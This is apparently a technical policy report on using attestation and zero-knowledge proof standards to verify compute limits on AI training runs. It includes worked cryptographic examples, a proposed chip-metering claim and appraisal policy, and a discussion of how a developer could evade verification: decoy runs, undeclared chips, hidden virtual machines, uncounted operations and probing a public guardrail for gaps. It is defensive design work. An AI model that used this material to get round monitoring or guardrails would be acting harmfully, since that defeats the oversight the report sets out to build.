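|---|---|---|
| Constraint system | Express a calculation as equations | Plonkish working group |
| Optimising system | Make the equations cheaper to prove | No group |
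| Interactive oracle proof | Check the equations at random points | No group |
| Polynomial commitments | Hold the prover to its polynomials | Oracle Compiler working group for the interface, but no group for any commitment scheme |
| Non-interactiveness compiler | Replace random choices with hashes | Fiat–Shamir working group, with a draft now at another body |

This planned work alone would not be enough to build a complete zk-SNARK. The Oracle Compiler group intends its compiler to work with any polynomial commitment scheme, so each scheme would need its own working group. ZKProof describes working groups on optimisation and interactive oracle proofs as "conceivable" and invites proposals.

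The Plonkish group is specifying the constraint system of Halo 2, an existing proof system. It also plans standard encodings for common cryptographic operations, including the AES cipher, the SHA-2 and SHA-3 hash functions and several signature types. These encodings could save a regime some work, since a proof about a committed and signed record has to repeat the hashing and signature checks inside the constraints. They do not cover the arithmetic of training a model.

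The fourth group works on Sigma protocols, which are complete proofs for simple relations and so do not belong to the chain of modules.

ZKProof also had five working groups before 2022. One of them, zkInterface, aimed to connect any front end (the software in which a programmer writes a statement) to any back end (the software that produces the proof). With such an interface, rival states could write a statement once and test it with independently developed provers. The groups produced useful documents, but ZKProof had no formal process for turning them into standards.

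### The Community Reference

ZKProof's Community Reference provides common terms and explains how proof systems work, including the role of interactive oracle proofs. Like RFC 9334 for attestation, it helps engineers understand one another but does not make their products compatible.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worked with ZKProof on open reference material between 2019 and 2024. A talk in May 2020 was titled "Towards Version 1.0 of the ZKProof Community Reference", but in February 2026 ZKProof was still referring readers to version 0.3.

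The document's terms nevertheless appear in government publications. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) cites it for the usual description of a proof of knowledge, in which the prover shows that it knows a secret witness *w* that satisfies a relation *R* with a public instance *x*. In the training example, the secret record of the run is part of the witness, and the agreed limit is part of the instance.

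### The route to an approved specification

ZKProof formed a Standards Committee in 2023 to manage the development of specifications. ZKProof sets out the following route:

1. A team submits an abstract of at most 350 words, together with an outline of the specification, a timetable and a list of planned code and test material. The committee approves the working group or asks for changes.
2. The group writes a proposal that should be as close as possible to a complete specification, and presents it in a public talk at a ZKProof event.
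3. After at least 90 days of feedback, the group produces a draft and a table showing how it dealt with each comment.
4. If the committee accepts the draft, it opens an official call for comments for at least another 90 days.
5. The group revises the draft and submits a final version. After consulting ZKProof's Steering Committee and Editors Team, the Standards Committee approves it or requests further review.

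The two comment periods take at least 180 days. ZKProof gives 18 months as an example of how long a group might need to write its initial draft, so a new specification could take more than two years. Updates to an approved specification can be faster, with review periods as short as 30 days.

ZKProof will publish approved specifications under a Creative Commons licence that permits copying and adaptation with attribution. Any reference code should have a permissive open-source licence. An inspectorate could therefore translate a specification, define a narrower profile of it or change it without ZKProof's permission.

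In January 2026, ZKProof described this process as in an early stage of implementation. Neither its account of the process nor its list of working groups included a specification that had completed all the steps.

### A Schnorr proof worked by hand

Sigma protocols are the most mature part of ZKProof's programme. The best-known example, which Claus Schnorr introduced in 1991, shows that the prover knows the secret exponent behind a public value. The prover sends a commitment, the proof verifier replies with a random challenge, and the prover sends a response.

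The calculation can be done by hand with small numbers. Multiplication is modulo 23, with 2 as the generator. The successive powers of 2 are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, after which they repeat, so the generator has order 11 and exponent arithmetic is modulo 11. The prover's secret is *x* = 7, and her public value is *X* = 2⁷ = 128, which is 13 modulo 23.

1. The prover chooses a random number *k* = 4, called a nonce, and sends the commitment *t* = 2⁴ = 16. She must keep this nonce secret, unlike the one that an inspectorate sends in attestation.
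2. The proof verifier sends a random challenge, *c* = 3.
3. The prover sends the response *s* = *k* + *cx* = 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, which is 3 modulo 11.
4. The proof verifier checks that 2ˢ = *t* × *X*ᶜ modulo 23. The left side is 2³ = 8. On the right, 13³ is 12 modulo 23, and 16 × 12 = 192, which is also 8.

An honest prover always passes, because 2 raised to the power *k* + *cx* equals 2ᵏ × (2ˣ)ᶜ. This is completeness.

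For soundness, suppose the prover could also answer a second challenge after sending the same commitment. For *c* = 4, the correct response is 4 + 4 × 7 = 32, which is 10 modulo 11. Dividing the difference between the responses by the difference between the challenges gives (10 − 3) / (4 − 3) = 7, the secret itself. Anyone who can answer two challenges can calculate the secret this way. A prover who doesn't know it can prepare for only one of the 11 possible challenges and will usually fail.

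The same calculation shows why a prover must never use a nonce twice. Anyone who saw two proofs with the same nonce and different challenges could compute the secret.

The protocol is zero-knowledge because someone who doesn't know the secret can still produce a record that passes the check by working backwards. For example, he can choose the challenge 5 and the response 9, then calculate the commitment that fits them. Since 2⁹ is 6 and 13⁵ is 4 modulo 23, the commitment times 4 must equal 6 modulo 23, so the commitment is 13 and his record is (13, 5, 9). If he picks the challenge and response at random, nobody can distinguish such records from real ones, so a real record cannot reveal anything about the secret.

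In a group this small, anyone can find the secret by trying all 11 exponents. Recovering the exponent is called the discrete logarithm problem, and real systems use groups in which nobody knows how to solve it efficiently. *Sigma Proofs for Linear Relations* (Orrù and Yun, 2026) uses elliptic-curve groups that allow more than 2²⁵⁰ challenges.

The interactive proof has two drawbacks for an AI verification regime. Its zero-knowledge property holds only if the proof verifier chooses the challenge honestly, and rival states may not want to rely on that. Orrù and Yun point out that the record cannot convince anyone who did not take part, because the proof verifier could have made it up. An inspectorate therefore could not show the other parties that a declaring party had proved its claim.

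### The Fiat–Shamir transformation

The Fiat–Shamir transformation addresses both problems by calculating the challenge with a hash function. The prover no longer needs a partner, and anyone can check the finished proof later. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù and Yun, 2026) specifies a version in which the hash covers an identifier for the application, the complete statement and the prover's commitment.

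In the small example, the prover would hash the identifier together with the numbers 23, 2, 13 and 16, and reduce the result modulo 11. If this gave a challenge of 3, her response would again be 3, and she could publish the commitment 16 and the response 3 as the proof. The proof verifier would repeat the hash to obtain the challenge and then do the same check as before.

A compact form of the proof contains the challenge and response instead. The proof verifier recovers the commitment by dividing 2³ by 13³ modulo 23, which gives 16. It then hashes this value with the other inputs and confirms that the result equals the challenge, 3.

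A cheating prover cannot choose a commitment to suit a known challenge, because any change to the commitment changes the hash. But she can try different commitments in private until she gets a challenge she can answer. This would take about 11 attempts in the example but is infeasible with 2²⁵⁰ challenges. The security proof treats the hash function's outputs as truly random, an idealisation called the random oracle model.

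The transformation fails if the hash omits part of the statement. Orrù and Yun illustrate this with a Chaum–Pedersen proof, which shows that two public values contain the same secret exponent. A declaring party might use such a proof to show that two sealed figures match. With the same small numbers, the claim could be that *X* = 2ˣ and *Y* = 3ˣ for a single *x*. The prover sends two commitments, *A* and *B*, and the proof verifier checks that 2ˢ = *A* × *X*ᶜ and 3ˢ = *B* × *Y*ᶜ.

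Suppose the software hashes only *A* and *B*. A cheat picks *A* = 16 and *B* = 2, and the hash gives the challenge 3. He picks the response 3 and only then solves the two equations for the public values, which gives *X* = 13 and *Y* = 16. Both checks succeed, with both sides equal to 8 in the first and 4 in the second. Yet the statement he "proved" is false, because modulo 23, 13 is 2⁷ but 3⁷ is 2, not 16. If the hash had included *X* and *Y*, choosing them afterwards would have changed the challenge. Orrù and Yun call the transformation "notoriously easy" to get wrong, and developers have made this mistake in real products.

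The identifier also has a security role. It has to specify the proof system, the encoding of messages and the application, so that nobody can present a proof made for one purpose as valid for another. It can include a period number to prevent reuse within the same application. A regime could use the identifier to tie a proof to a particular agreement and reporting period. Orrù and Yun advise the prover and the proof verifier to each construct the identifier independently, because an adversary who controls it could get a proof accepted for a purpose it was not made for.

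### The two drafts at the IRTF

Both documents by Orrù and Yun replace earlier drafts that had "zkproof" in their file names. They now belong to the Crypto Forum Research Group, part of the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), which carries out longer-term research alongside the IETF's standards work. ZKProof encourages other standards organisations to build on its specifications in this way. The current version of *Sigma Proofs for Linear Relations*, 03, dates from 17 August 2026 and expires in February 2027. The current version of *Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, 04, dates from 2 November 2026 and expires in May 2027.

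IRTF documents can become RFCs but not IETF standards. They can be published only as Informational or Experimental RFCs, and publication does not mean that the IETF community has agreed on the content. Both drafts are intended for Informational status. RFC 9334 has the same status but does have IETF consensus. Readers who see only an RFC number could miss this difference, so an agreement that cites an RFC should also state which body produced it.

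An IRTF document can still become important in practice. The IRTF's RFC 7748 (2016) describes elliptic curves that web browsers now use to set up secure connections. A regime could adopt the proof specifications by reference in the same way, provided its own experts had reviewed them.

The Sigma draft covers statements expressible as linear equations in the secret numbers, with points on an elliptic curve as coefficients. Schnorr's proof is the simplest case, with one equation and one secret. Statements can also be about Pedersen commitments, which hide a number *m* as *C* = *mG* + *rH*, where *G* and *H* are public points and *r* is random. A prover can combine several statements into one proof that all of them are true. The draft does not cover proofs that at least one of several statements is true.

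It can also express range proofs, which show that a hidden number lies between two limits. The basic step shows that a commitment *C* contains either 0 or 1. The prover demonstrates knowledge of numbers *b*, *r* and *s* such that

*C* = *bG* + *rH* and *C* = *bC* + *sH*.

Substituting the first equation into the right side of the second gives *C* = *b*²*G* + (*br* + *s*)*H*. If nobody knows how *G* and *H* are related, *b* must equal *b*², so *b* is 0 or 1. Repeating this for each binary digit limits the size of the whole number. A declaring party could show that a committed total is below 10²⁶ without revealing the total, but this would not show that it came from a real training run.

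Test material makes up well over half of the draft's 97 pages. It includes valid proofs and deliberately faulty ones that a correct implementation must reject. This would be valuable to rival states that each wanted to write their own proof verifier, because they could run the same tests and compare results.

Quantum computers are a more serious limitation. Orrù and Yun advise against using these relations where an adversary might have one. The proof would remain sound, but a machine that could compute discrete logarithms could open a Pedersen commitment to any value. A declaring party could commit to one total today and claim years later that it had committed to another. An agreement meant to last for decades would therefore need a different type of commitment, or a plan to replace this one.

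### NIST's Threshold Call

NIST began its own collection of reference material in January 2026 with the call by Brandão and Peralta. Its main subject is threshold schemes, in which several parties share a cryptographic key so that no single machine ever holds all of it. The call also accepts zero-knowledge proofs of knowledge, in a category labelled S6. Each submission must be a package of four parts:

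- a technical specification, including the reasons for the design and an analysis of its security
- a reference implementation under an open-source licence, with instructions and scripts for building, testing and measuring it
- a report on experimental evaluation, with measurements of performance
- notes on patent claims connected with the team, its sponsors or its employers

The notes do not have to cover patents held by outsiders, so a regime could not treat a blank list as permission to use the system. For at least three years after submission, teams should also disclose any vulnerabilities they discover.

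Proof systems in S6 can be specialised or general. A general system should place its constraints in a separate file that both the prover and the proof verifier read. Replacing this file changes the statement being proved without changing the rest of the software. This would suit an AI verification regime, because the parties could examine the proof software once and then negotiate over the much shorter file.

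Every team must also demonstrate a proof related to another category in the call. Brandão and Peralta suggest proving knowledge of the prime factors of an RSA modulus, the key that encrypts a given AES plaintext to a given ciphertext, or the input that produced a given hash. These computations are far smaller than model training.

The minimum security levels are about 128 bits against attacks that depend on computing power and 40 bits for statistical soundness. At 40 bits, a cheat has roughly one chance in a trillion per attempt. That may be enough in a live exchange, where every failure exposes the cheat. After a Fiat–Shamir transformation, however, a cheat might be able to make a trillion attempts in private. Brandão and Peralta warn that a level below 128 bits would then be too low, and mention repeated hashing as one way to make each attempt require more computation.

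Before submitting a package, a team must publish a short preview and give a talk. Five of the 60 previews that NIST lists include S6.

| Team | Members | Approach | Preview round | Patent notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmivitz | 8 | "VOLE in the head", which builds proofs mainly from symmetric cryptography | First | No |
| SmallWood | 2 | Hash functions | First | No |
| Zama | 13 | A proof system called ZHEnith, alongside encryption schemes | First | Yes |
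| LaZer | 4 | Lattices | Second | No |
| ark-pq | 4 | Zero-knowledge proofs, without further detail in the list | Third | No |

Zama's patent notice covers its whole preview, so it may concern the encryption schemes rather than the proof system. Cryptographers expect schemes built on hash functions or lattices to withstand quantum computers, so some of these proposals could eventually fill the gap that Orrù and Yun leave open.

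The original timetable required complete packages by 19 October 2026. NIST has since said that it will confirm the deadlines only after the third round of preview talks, which ended on 13 October. It also planned to publish a template for the packages after those talks. Public analysis will follow the submissions. In January, NIST expected to publish an initial report in about 2027.

The call may not lead to a standard. NIST wants to learn which techniques are practical and secure, and may recommend a more focused process in its report. A regime that waited for an official US standard for general-purpose proofs could wait for years, and some parties might object to a standard from a US government agency anyway. The packages should be useful sooner, since anyone will be able to examine the specifications and run the code.

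### ISO/IEC 27565

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* as international standard ISO/IEC 27565 in February 2026. It offers guidelines on using zero-knowledge proofs to reduce the personal data that people disclose to organisations. For example, a customer might prove that she is over 18 without giving her date of birth. Other business uses include fraud prevention, auctions, proof of disability, blockchains and central bank digital currencies.

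The standard explains the parts of a proof system and sets out privacy requirements such as data minimisation and unlinkability, which prevents others from connecting a person's separate uses of a service. An annex gives an example of securely comparing two numbers, an operation that a check against a training limit would need. The standard is a guide to choosing and applying proofs, so engineers would still need a detailed specification to make two products work together.

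Its main examples also start from a source that both sides trust, such as a government that has issued a signed identity document. An AI verification regime has no obvious equivalent, because the declaring party usually produces the records of a training run. The terminology differs too. ISO/IEC define a verifier as an entity that relies on a verified proof and note that this is often the relying party, so in an AI agreement their "verifier" would probably be the inspectorate.

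## What the specifications leave a regime to define

The attestation and proof specifications standardise how to package and check a claim, but they leave the claim's content to whoever uses them. The IETF's charter for the RATS working group leaves out formats for appraisal policies, and in the proof drafts the user supplies the statement to be proved. The first premise of the case for reuse therefore holds only if a regime can write the missing parts itself.

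### A declared cluster

Suppose a developer declares a cluster of 8,192 accelerators, each with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations a second. The agreement limits any training run to 10²⁵ operations. In 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, the cluster could perform

8,192 × 10¹⁵ × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵

operations at its peak rate, about twice the limit. It would reach the limit after 14 days.

The developer declares one training run during this period, for a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The run would be 16% below the limit, with the chips working at an average of 40% of their peak rate.

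Attestation of identity and firmware would show the inspectorate 8,192 genuine chips with approved firmware. The result would be the same if the chips had averaged 50% of peak and broken the limit, or if they had spent the month answering users' questions and trained nothing. An inventory of chips could rule out a breach only for a smaller cluster, because fewer than about 3,850 of these accelerators cannot perform 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, although they could if they ran for longer.

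### AI claims in current drafts

The RATS charter lists facts that a relying party might want to know about a machine, including its identity, composition, configuration and operational state, and measurements of the steps that led to that state. A count of training operations could fit this description, but no RATS format defines one. For accelerators, *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) covers evidence of the device's identity and the state of its firmware and configuration.

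Several individual drafts propose claims about AI. In *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, Messous (2026) notes that EAT defines no claims specific to AI and suggests more than a dozen. They include hashes of a model's weights and architecture, an identifier for its training data, and lists of what an agent may do. None of these claims counts operations. The training-data identifier is a text string, so it names a dataset without measuring it. Messous works for Huawei, and this version of the draft was due to expire in August 2026.

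The other proposals concern finished models. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) describes a signed receipt that links a model's identity to hashes of one input and one output. An expired IETF draft, *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, would have added claims about the abilities of AI agents. Extending EAT to AI is evidently not very difficult, but nobody has yet done it for a limit on training.

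### A metering claim

A regime could write its own extension. The following example shows a report from one chip in the cluster on the twelfth day of the run. It uses simplified identifiers and omits the signature and the firmware and software measurements.

```json
{
  "eat_profile": "example/training-meter#1",
  "eat_nonce": "Zk3vQ1xTbWc=",
  "ueid": "chip-0417",
  "training-meter": {
    "run": "run-7",
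    "start-weights": "sha-256:4be1...",
    "day": 12,
    "seconds": 86400,
    "operations-e12": 34180000,
    "run-total-e12": 410160000,
    "previous-report": "sha-256:90ac..."
  }
}
```

EAT already defines the first three fields, and everything inside `training-meter` would be new. The meter counts in units of 10¹² because a chip's daily total, about 3.4 × 10¹⁹, is too large for the 64-bit integers that most software uses. Each report contains a hash of the previous one, so the developer cannot remove or replace a day's report without breaking the chain.

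The meter needs a reliable source for its count. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) suggests that the chips' existing performance counters might help, but warns that researchers have used such counters to extract secrets from TEEs. A daily total should reveal much less than the detailed readings used in those attacks.

The parties would also have to define what counts as an operation. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which can add up to a third to the work. A hardware counter could then record 1.12 × 10²⁵ operations for the run, while the rule of thumb gives 8.4 × 10²⁴. Whether the run exceeded the limit would depend on whether the recalculations counted. The parties would need a similar rule for low-precision arithmetic, which many accelerators perform at a higher rate.

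The definition of a run matters just as much. A developer could stop at 9 × 10²⁴ operations, save the weights and declare a new run that starts from them. The `start-weights` field is meant to expose this. If every run records a hash of its final weights, the inspectorate can add up the operations across runs that continue from one another.

The reference values would include the hashes of the approved firmware and metering program, the keys of all 8,192 chips, and the chips' peak rate. CoRIM can already carry hashes and keys. Gloria Z explains that a flag or start-up argument outside the measurement can change what a program does without changing its hash, so the measurement of the metering program has to include its settings.

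An appraisal policy for this case could have four rules:

1. Reject a report if its signature or nonce is wrong, or if the firmware or metering program does not match the reference values.
2. Reject a daily count above 8.64 × 10¹⁹, the most that one chip can perform.
3. For every missing or rejected report, assume that the chip worked at its peak rate on the declared run.
4. Add the counts for all chips and all connected runs, and compare the total with 10²⁵.

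Under the third rule, the developer gains nothing by withholding reports. The cluster should produce 245,760 daily reports in 30 days, and each missing one raises the total by about 5.2 × 10¹⁹, the difference between a chip's peak and its average. The developer could lose about 30,600 reports, or 12%, before the total reached the limit. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a general form of this reasoning, in which a data centre's operator accounts for its chips' work and shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. They caution that this is hard to show with most methods of classifying what chips are doing.

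EAR could carry the result, but only with new fields. Its existing status describes whether an attester is trustworthy, not whether the developer has complied. A genuine chip with an approved meter could receive an affirming status while truthfully reporting its share of a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The new fields would need to give the total number of operations, the number of missing reports and a separate finding on whether the run exceeded the limit.

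### The same claim as a proof

Most of the difficulty in the simple proof statement for a training limit is in operations(*w*), the function that counts the operations in the secret record *w*. A fuller version for the declared run could be as follows.

The **public instance** contains the limit *L* = 10²⁵, the number of training steps *T*, a commitment to the training specification, dataset and starting weights, and another commitment to the weights after each step.

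The **private witness** contains the specification *S*, the dataset *D*, the weights *W*₀ to *W*ₜ for every step up to *T*, the random seed, and the random numbers that hide the committed values.

The **relation** holds if:

1. all the commitments open to the values in the witness;
2. for each step *t*, the batch *B*ₜ is the one that *S* and the seed select from *D*;
3. for each step, *W*ₜ = Step(*S*, *W*ₜ₋₁, *B*ₜ);
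4. the running total, which starts at zero and grows by *f*(*S*) at each step, is at most *L* after step *T*.

If each batch has 14 million tokens, the run takes one million steps. Each step adds 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.4 × 10⁷ = 8.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, so the final total is again 8.4 × 10²⁴. Condition 4 therefore needs only simple arithmetic and a comparison, which existing range proofs can handle. Condition 3 covers the entire training run. Without it, the developer could commit to the specification of a small model and train a large one.

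The function *f* calculates the number of operations from the specification, while the meter counts the operations the chips perform. The two methods could give different totals for the same honest run, for example if the developer repeats calculations to save memory and the specification omits the repeats. An agreement that used both methods would have to define which total applies.

| Part | Existing material | What the regime would have to add |
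|---|---|---|
| Evidence | EAT, with fields for the chip's identity and the nonce | The metering claim and definitions of an operation and a run |
| Reference values | CoRIM | The values themselves, including the chip register and peak rates |
| Appraisal policies | No common format | Both policies and a format for them |
| Attestation result | EAR | A total and a finding on compliance |
| Comparison with the limit | Range proofs in the Sigma draft | An encoding of the total |
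| Proof of the training steps | No specification | A format for *S*, the arithmetic of training and the rules for selecting batches |
| Link between the record and the chips | No specification | A procedure for making commitments during training |

### A proposal for proving frontier training

The proof of the training steps is by far the largest gap in the table. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in a June 2026 preprint, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, that this gap could be closed within about three years. They begin with reasons to doubt this. The fastest existing system takes up to 15 minutes to prove one forward pass (a single calculation of a model's output) for a model with 13 billion parameters. An earlier estimate put the overhead of proving a training run at about 500,000 times the original computation.

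Existing proof systems also do not establish what an accelerator computed, because they prove a slightly different calculation. They use exact arithmetic, while accelerators round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which the chip adds numbers.

The proposed method checks small random parts of the actual calculation:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the specification, dataset and starting weights. The auditor commits to a secret random seed.
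2. During training, the accelerators hash six intermediate results in every layer of the model at every step, and the developer publishes the hashes.
3. The auditor signs the completed chain of hashes and only then reveals the seed, which determines the steps and numbers to check.
4. The developer reloads the stored weights, repeats the selected steps and proves in zero knowledge that the chosen numbers match both the hashes and the committed specification.

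The order is essential. A developer who knew the seed in advance could cheat everywhere else.

An auditor who checks 4,605 random entries in a table of results would miss a falsification of 1% of the table with probability 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. Sampling reduces the size of the proof for one step of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints to 2.6 × 10¹³. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving this step would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000.

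For a compute limit, they expect the checks to be much cheaper, because each way of understating the total leaves a specific trace. If the model is larger than declared, its committed weights will have the wrong dimensions. If the developer trains it for additional steps, a device the auditor has installed on the network will count too many exchanges between servers. Additional training data would show up in random checks of the inputs. In the cluster example, the developer would need 16.7 trillion tokens instead of 14 trillion to reach the limit, so about 16% of the steps would use undeclared data. By their formula, 27 random checks would have a just over 99% chance of detecting this. They estimate that checking a compute limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

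These figures are mostly estimates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the developer's own costs to rise by 2–10% for a $100 million training run, mainly because the accelerators' arithmetic has to be repeatable to the last bit. They measured this part of the increase at 1.6–8.2%, but on a seven-billion-parameter model using eight GPUs. The measurement does not cover a common way of splitting each layer between GPUs, for which the available repeatable settings lose 64–89% of the communication bandwidth. They propose new software to avoid that loss.

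A thorough audit also costs more than the headline figure. The paper's example of a mixed programme of checks costs $326,000 but includes only ten proofs of complete steps. Elsewhere, the paper calculates a probability of about 0.00004 that the auditor would miss a run in which 1% of the steps are false, but this assumes 1,000 sampled steps. It puts the worst-case cost of 500 to 1,000 random checks at $7–14 million, which is at least as much as most of its range for the developer's own overhead.

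Sampling suits some rules better than others. If an auditor samples 1,000 of a million steps, the chance of finding one particular false step is 0.1%. Missing that step would hardly matter for a compute limit, since each step contributes a millionth of the total, but it would matter a great deal for a ban on training with a particular document.

The largest technical uncertainty, and one of 13 open problems, is backpropagation, the part of training that calculates how to adjust the weights. Nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of it for a full language model in the accelerators' own arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues aim to start with a model of only a million parameters, and acknowledge that they would have to redesign the protocol if this failed. The design also covers only the first phase of training, and only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every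 token. It would need extensions for reinforcement learning, for runs across several data centres, and for mixture-of-experts models, which activate a small part of the network at a time. Developers now rely heavily on all three, so the 36-month estimate applies to a proof of concept for a fairly narrow case.

### Prototypes for narrower claims

Researchers have built working systems that attest claims about finished models. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes one that attests a model's score on a safety test when the developer and the auditor do not trust each other. If necessary, the developer first compresses the model inside a TEE, which signs a statement linking the compressed version to the original. The developer and the auditor then send the encrypted model and test to a fresh TEE, which runs the test and publishes the score, signed together with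 hashes of the model, test code and test data. When people later use the model, another TEE checks that its hash matches the one in the published result.

The prototype ran a compressed version of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in an Amazon Web Services enclave. It scored 51.4% on 500 questions from a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the GPU. The cost per 100,000 tokens was $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and $0.12 on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report an overhead of 21.7 times relative to a GPU, but this figure matches the cost on the processor cores without an enclave. At their prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. They expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times on GPUs with confidential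 computing.

Running the same audit on several kinds of TEE, and letting each party decide which attestation to believe, would reduce dependence on one manufacturer. But a flaw in any one TEE could expose the model and the test. Rival states would have to weigh that risk, since each might trust only hardware made in its own country.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem closer to the metering example. A developer claims that its AI agent uses a particular guardrail, a program that blocks unsafe inputs or outputs, but wants to keep the agent private. The TEE first loads and measures an open-source program containing the guardrail. It then loads the private agent, whose inputs and outputs must pass through that program. For each response, the TEE signs the program's measurement together with a hash of the user's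 message and the response.

Jin and colleagues tested whether users could detect tampering. Verification correctly failed in all 10 trials with altered guardrail code, all 100 with a changed byte in the attestation and all 100 with a changed response. The enclave made responses and guardrail checks 25–38% slower, and each attestation took about a tenth of a second. The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, mainly because the enclave needed much more memory.

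A valid attestation in this system shows only that the guardrail ran. In the experiment, a guardrail for harmful content recognised 54% of unsafe examples. Because the guardrail's code is public, a malicious developer can also search for ways around it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against presenting the attestation as proof of safety. An approved training meter would have the same weakness, because a developer could study its code for operations it fails to count.

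The private agent could contain code that interferes with the guardrail from inside the enclave, so Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompts and other material that cannot run as a program. A training meter could not use this solution, because the developer's private material would include the training code. The meter would have to run somewhere the training code cannot reach, perhaps in the chip's firmware.

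Neither prototype attests a training run. RAND lists AICert, Mithril Security's tool for tracing how a model was trained, but warns that it was still under development in August 2025 and unsuitable for production.

### When the machine's holder is under inspection

RFC 9334 gives the example of a manufacturer that releases a machine-learning model only to a trustworthy device. In an early draft, the IETF (2021) explained that the manufacturer may want to hide the model's details even from the customer, so the remote party distrusts whoever holds the machine, as it would under an AI agreement. But the manufacturer can withhold its model, whereas a holder under inspection already owns the model, the data and the chips. The holder can therefore train on a machine that never attests, so the third rule of the metering policy counts every missing report as a day's work at full speed.

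The roles are also reversed for confidentiality. *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* (Tschofenig and Lehmann, 2026) addresses "coercive uses of RATS", in which a malicious attestation verifier or relying party extracts information that the attester would not otherwise disclose. An inspectorate would compel disclosure as part of its job, and a declaring party could reasonably fear that the inspectorate would collect more than the agreement allows. Tschofenig and Lehmann propose restricting sensitive evidence to authorised attestation verifiers and using selective disclosure or zero-knowledge proofs in the results. For the cluster, the inspectorate might receive only a proof that the total is below 10²⁵, although it would then have to trust whoever appraised the individual reports.

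### Unrecorded work and undeclared machines

Gloria Z divides the inspectorate's checking of declarations into three tasks: confirming that the declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, and that the declarations are complete. Metering and proofs help mainly with the first two.

A truthful record may still describe the wrong run. The developer could prove every step of a decoy run of 10²⁴ operations, which would take about 5% of the cluster's capacity over 30 days, and still have enough capacity left to exceed the limit with a secret run. To guard against invented records, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues rely on network taps, which monitor traffic between servers but not between the GPUs inside each one.

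Attestation has a similar gap because it normally covers one protected virtual machine, not the whole chip. Gloria Z points out that an operator could start a second virtual machine beside the approved one, with a different model and no monitoring. Neither machine could detect the other. The metering claim avoids this gap only if its counter covers all work on the accelerator, including work outside the approved program.

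A stricter limit would require more complete records as well as lower totals, because less unrecorded work would be enough to reach it. Gloria Z calculates that 1% of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. In the cluster example, 1% is 82 chips, which would need almost four years to reach 10²⁵, while 10% of the chips would need 141 days.

Gloria Z suggests combining power and network measurements with surprise tests. In one test, the inspectorate requests a rapid calculation on data that should already be in a chip's fast memory. If the chip has been secretly switched to another task, the data must be loaded first and the result arrives too late. She considers the completeness of declarations one of the problems with no settled design, even for a known data centre.

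None of these measures would reveal chips that the developer never declared. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory is more promising than searching for secret data centres, and suggest that inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to make sure they stay in place. They doubt that a regime could safely exempt small sites, because developers are learning to spread training across several locations. At the rate assumed here, 5,000 undeclared accelerators, their example of a small to medium amount, could reach 10²⁵ operations in 23 days at peak, and every report from the declared cluster would still be correct.

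## Open-source code for attestation and proofs

The parties to a verification regime will need software to check whatever claims it defines. The second premise of the case for reuse is that usable code already exists and that rival states could inspect, build and run it themselves. Much of the attestation code comes from projects that the Confidential Computing Consortium hosts. The code for proofs consists of small specifications with good test material and much larger proving systems that have no common standard.

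### The Consortium's projects

The Confidential Computing Consortium supports open-source projects and working groups, but leaves attestation protocols to standards bodies such as the IETF. Its Technical Advisory Council coordinates the projects and recommends how to fund them, according to the Consortium's *Committees*.

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Project progression policy* defines three stages. Incubation projects do not have to be ready for production, and the policy advises users to evaluate them carefully. To reach Graduation, a project must document successful production use by at least two independent organisations and win a two-thirds vote of the council. Emeritus projects are at or near the end of their lives.

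In May 2026, the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Current Projects* listed 14 projects but not their stages, so the last column below relies mostly on annual reviews and other news collected with the consortium's *Welcome to the October 2026 Newsletter* (2026).

| Project | Purpose | Signs of maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Certifier Framework | Handles attestation from several manufacturers' hardware in a common way | Progress report in August 2026 |
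| COCONUT-SVSM | Provides secure services to protected virtual machines | Monthly development releases |
| dstack | Deploys packaged applications in TEEs | Activity roughly doubled in a year; stable 0.6 release pending |
| Enarx | Runs one program unchanged on different TEEs | Maintained, but looking for contributors |
| Gramine | Runs existing Linux applications in TEEs | Broad production use; newer version for Intel TDX not yet mature |
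| Islet | Brings confidential computing to phones and other Arm devices | Annual review in November 2025 |
| Keystone | Builds TEEs on the RISC-V processor architecture | Emeritus since mid-2026 |
| ManaTEE | Lets organisations analyse private data together | TikTok case study in April 2026 |
| Occlum | Runs unmodified programs in TEEs | Stage not listed |
| Open Enclave SDK | Offers developers one interface to different TEEs | Release every six months; not seeking graduation |
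| SPDM Tools | Implements SPDM and related device protocols | Supports SPDM 1.4 |
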